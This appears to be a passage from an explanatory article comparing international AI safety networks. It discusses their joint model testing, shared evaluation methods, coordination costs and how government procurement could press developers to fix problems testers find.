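| Institute network | Joint tests, eight principles, a best-practice guide | More guidance, especially on agents |
| China's association | Its launch, with a role in representing China abroad | Any testing role of its own |
| WAICO | Founding agreement, with China's ratification | Standards, training and joint projects |
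| Global South Network | Its launch | Five projects |
| ILINA Program | Research on access to AI models in Africa | No specific project |

The institute network is the only one of the five that has published joint tests, so it currently has the most to offer a scientist who wants to learn how to evaluate models. Common methods also make a new group's findings harder to dismiss. If testers in Malawi record the model version, settings and scoring rules as the guide recommends, an institute in London can repeat their test. If both get the same result, a developer would struggle to blame poor methods.

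The institutes have already chosen to focus on evaluation, and a newcomer would have little chance of changing that. The gender and procurement projects would fit badly into a network devoted to measurement, so people who want to work on them have good reason to build something separate.

Each new network also needs meetings, staff and money. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras noted at the New Delhi launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. Coordination matters most in countries with few specialists, who could easily spend all their research time representing their country in four networks.

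Research groups can combine the two approaches more easily than governments can, because they don't have to sign treaties. For example, midwives in Malawi could choose emergencies as a subject and write questions about them in their own languages. The Global South Network could run the questions on several chatbots, and Kenya's testers could then propose them for a joint test, with the institutes supplying the checks.

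Neither kind of network can force a developer to fix the problems that testers find. At the New Delhi summit, AI companies committed to sharing data on how people use their models and to developing multilingual tests. But Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the network's launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". The procurement project could help create a penalty. If a health ministry refuses to buy a chatbot until it passes the midwives' test, the developer has a financial reason to fix it, and that reason would be stronger if several ministries used the same test.
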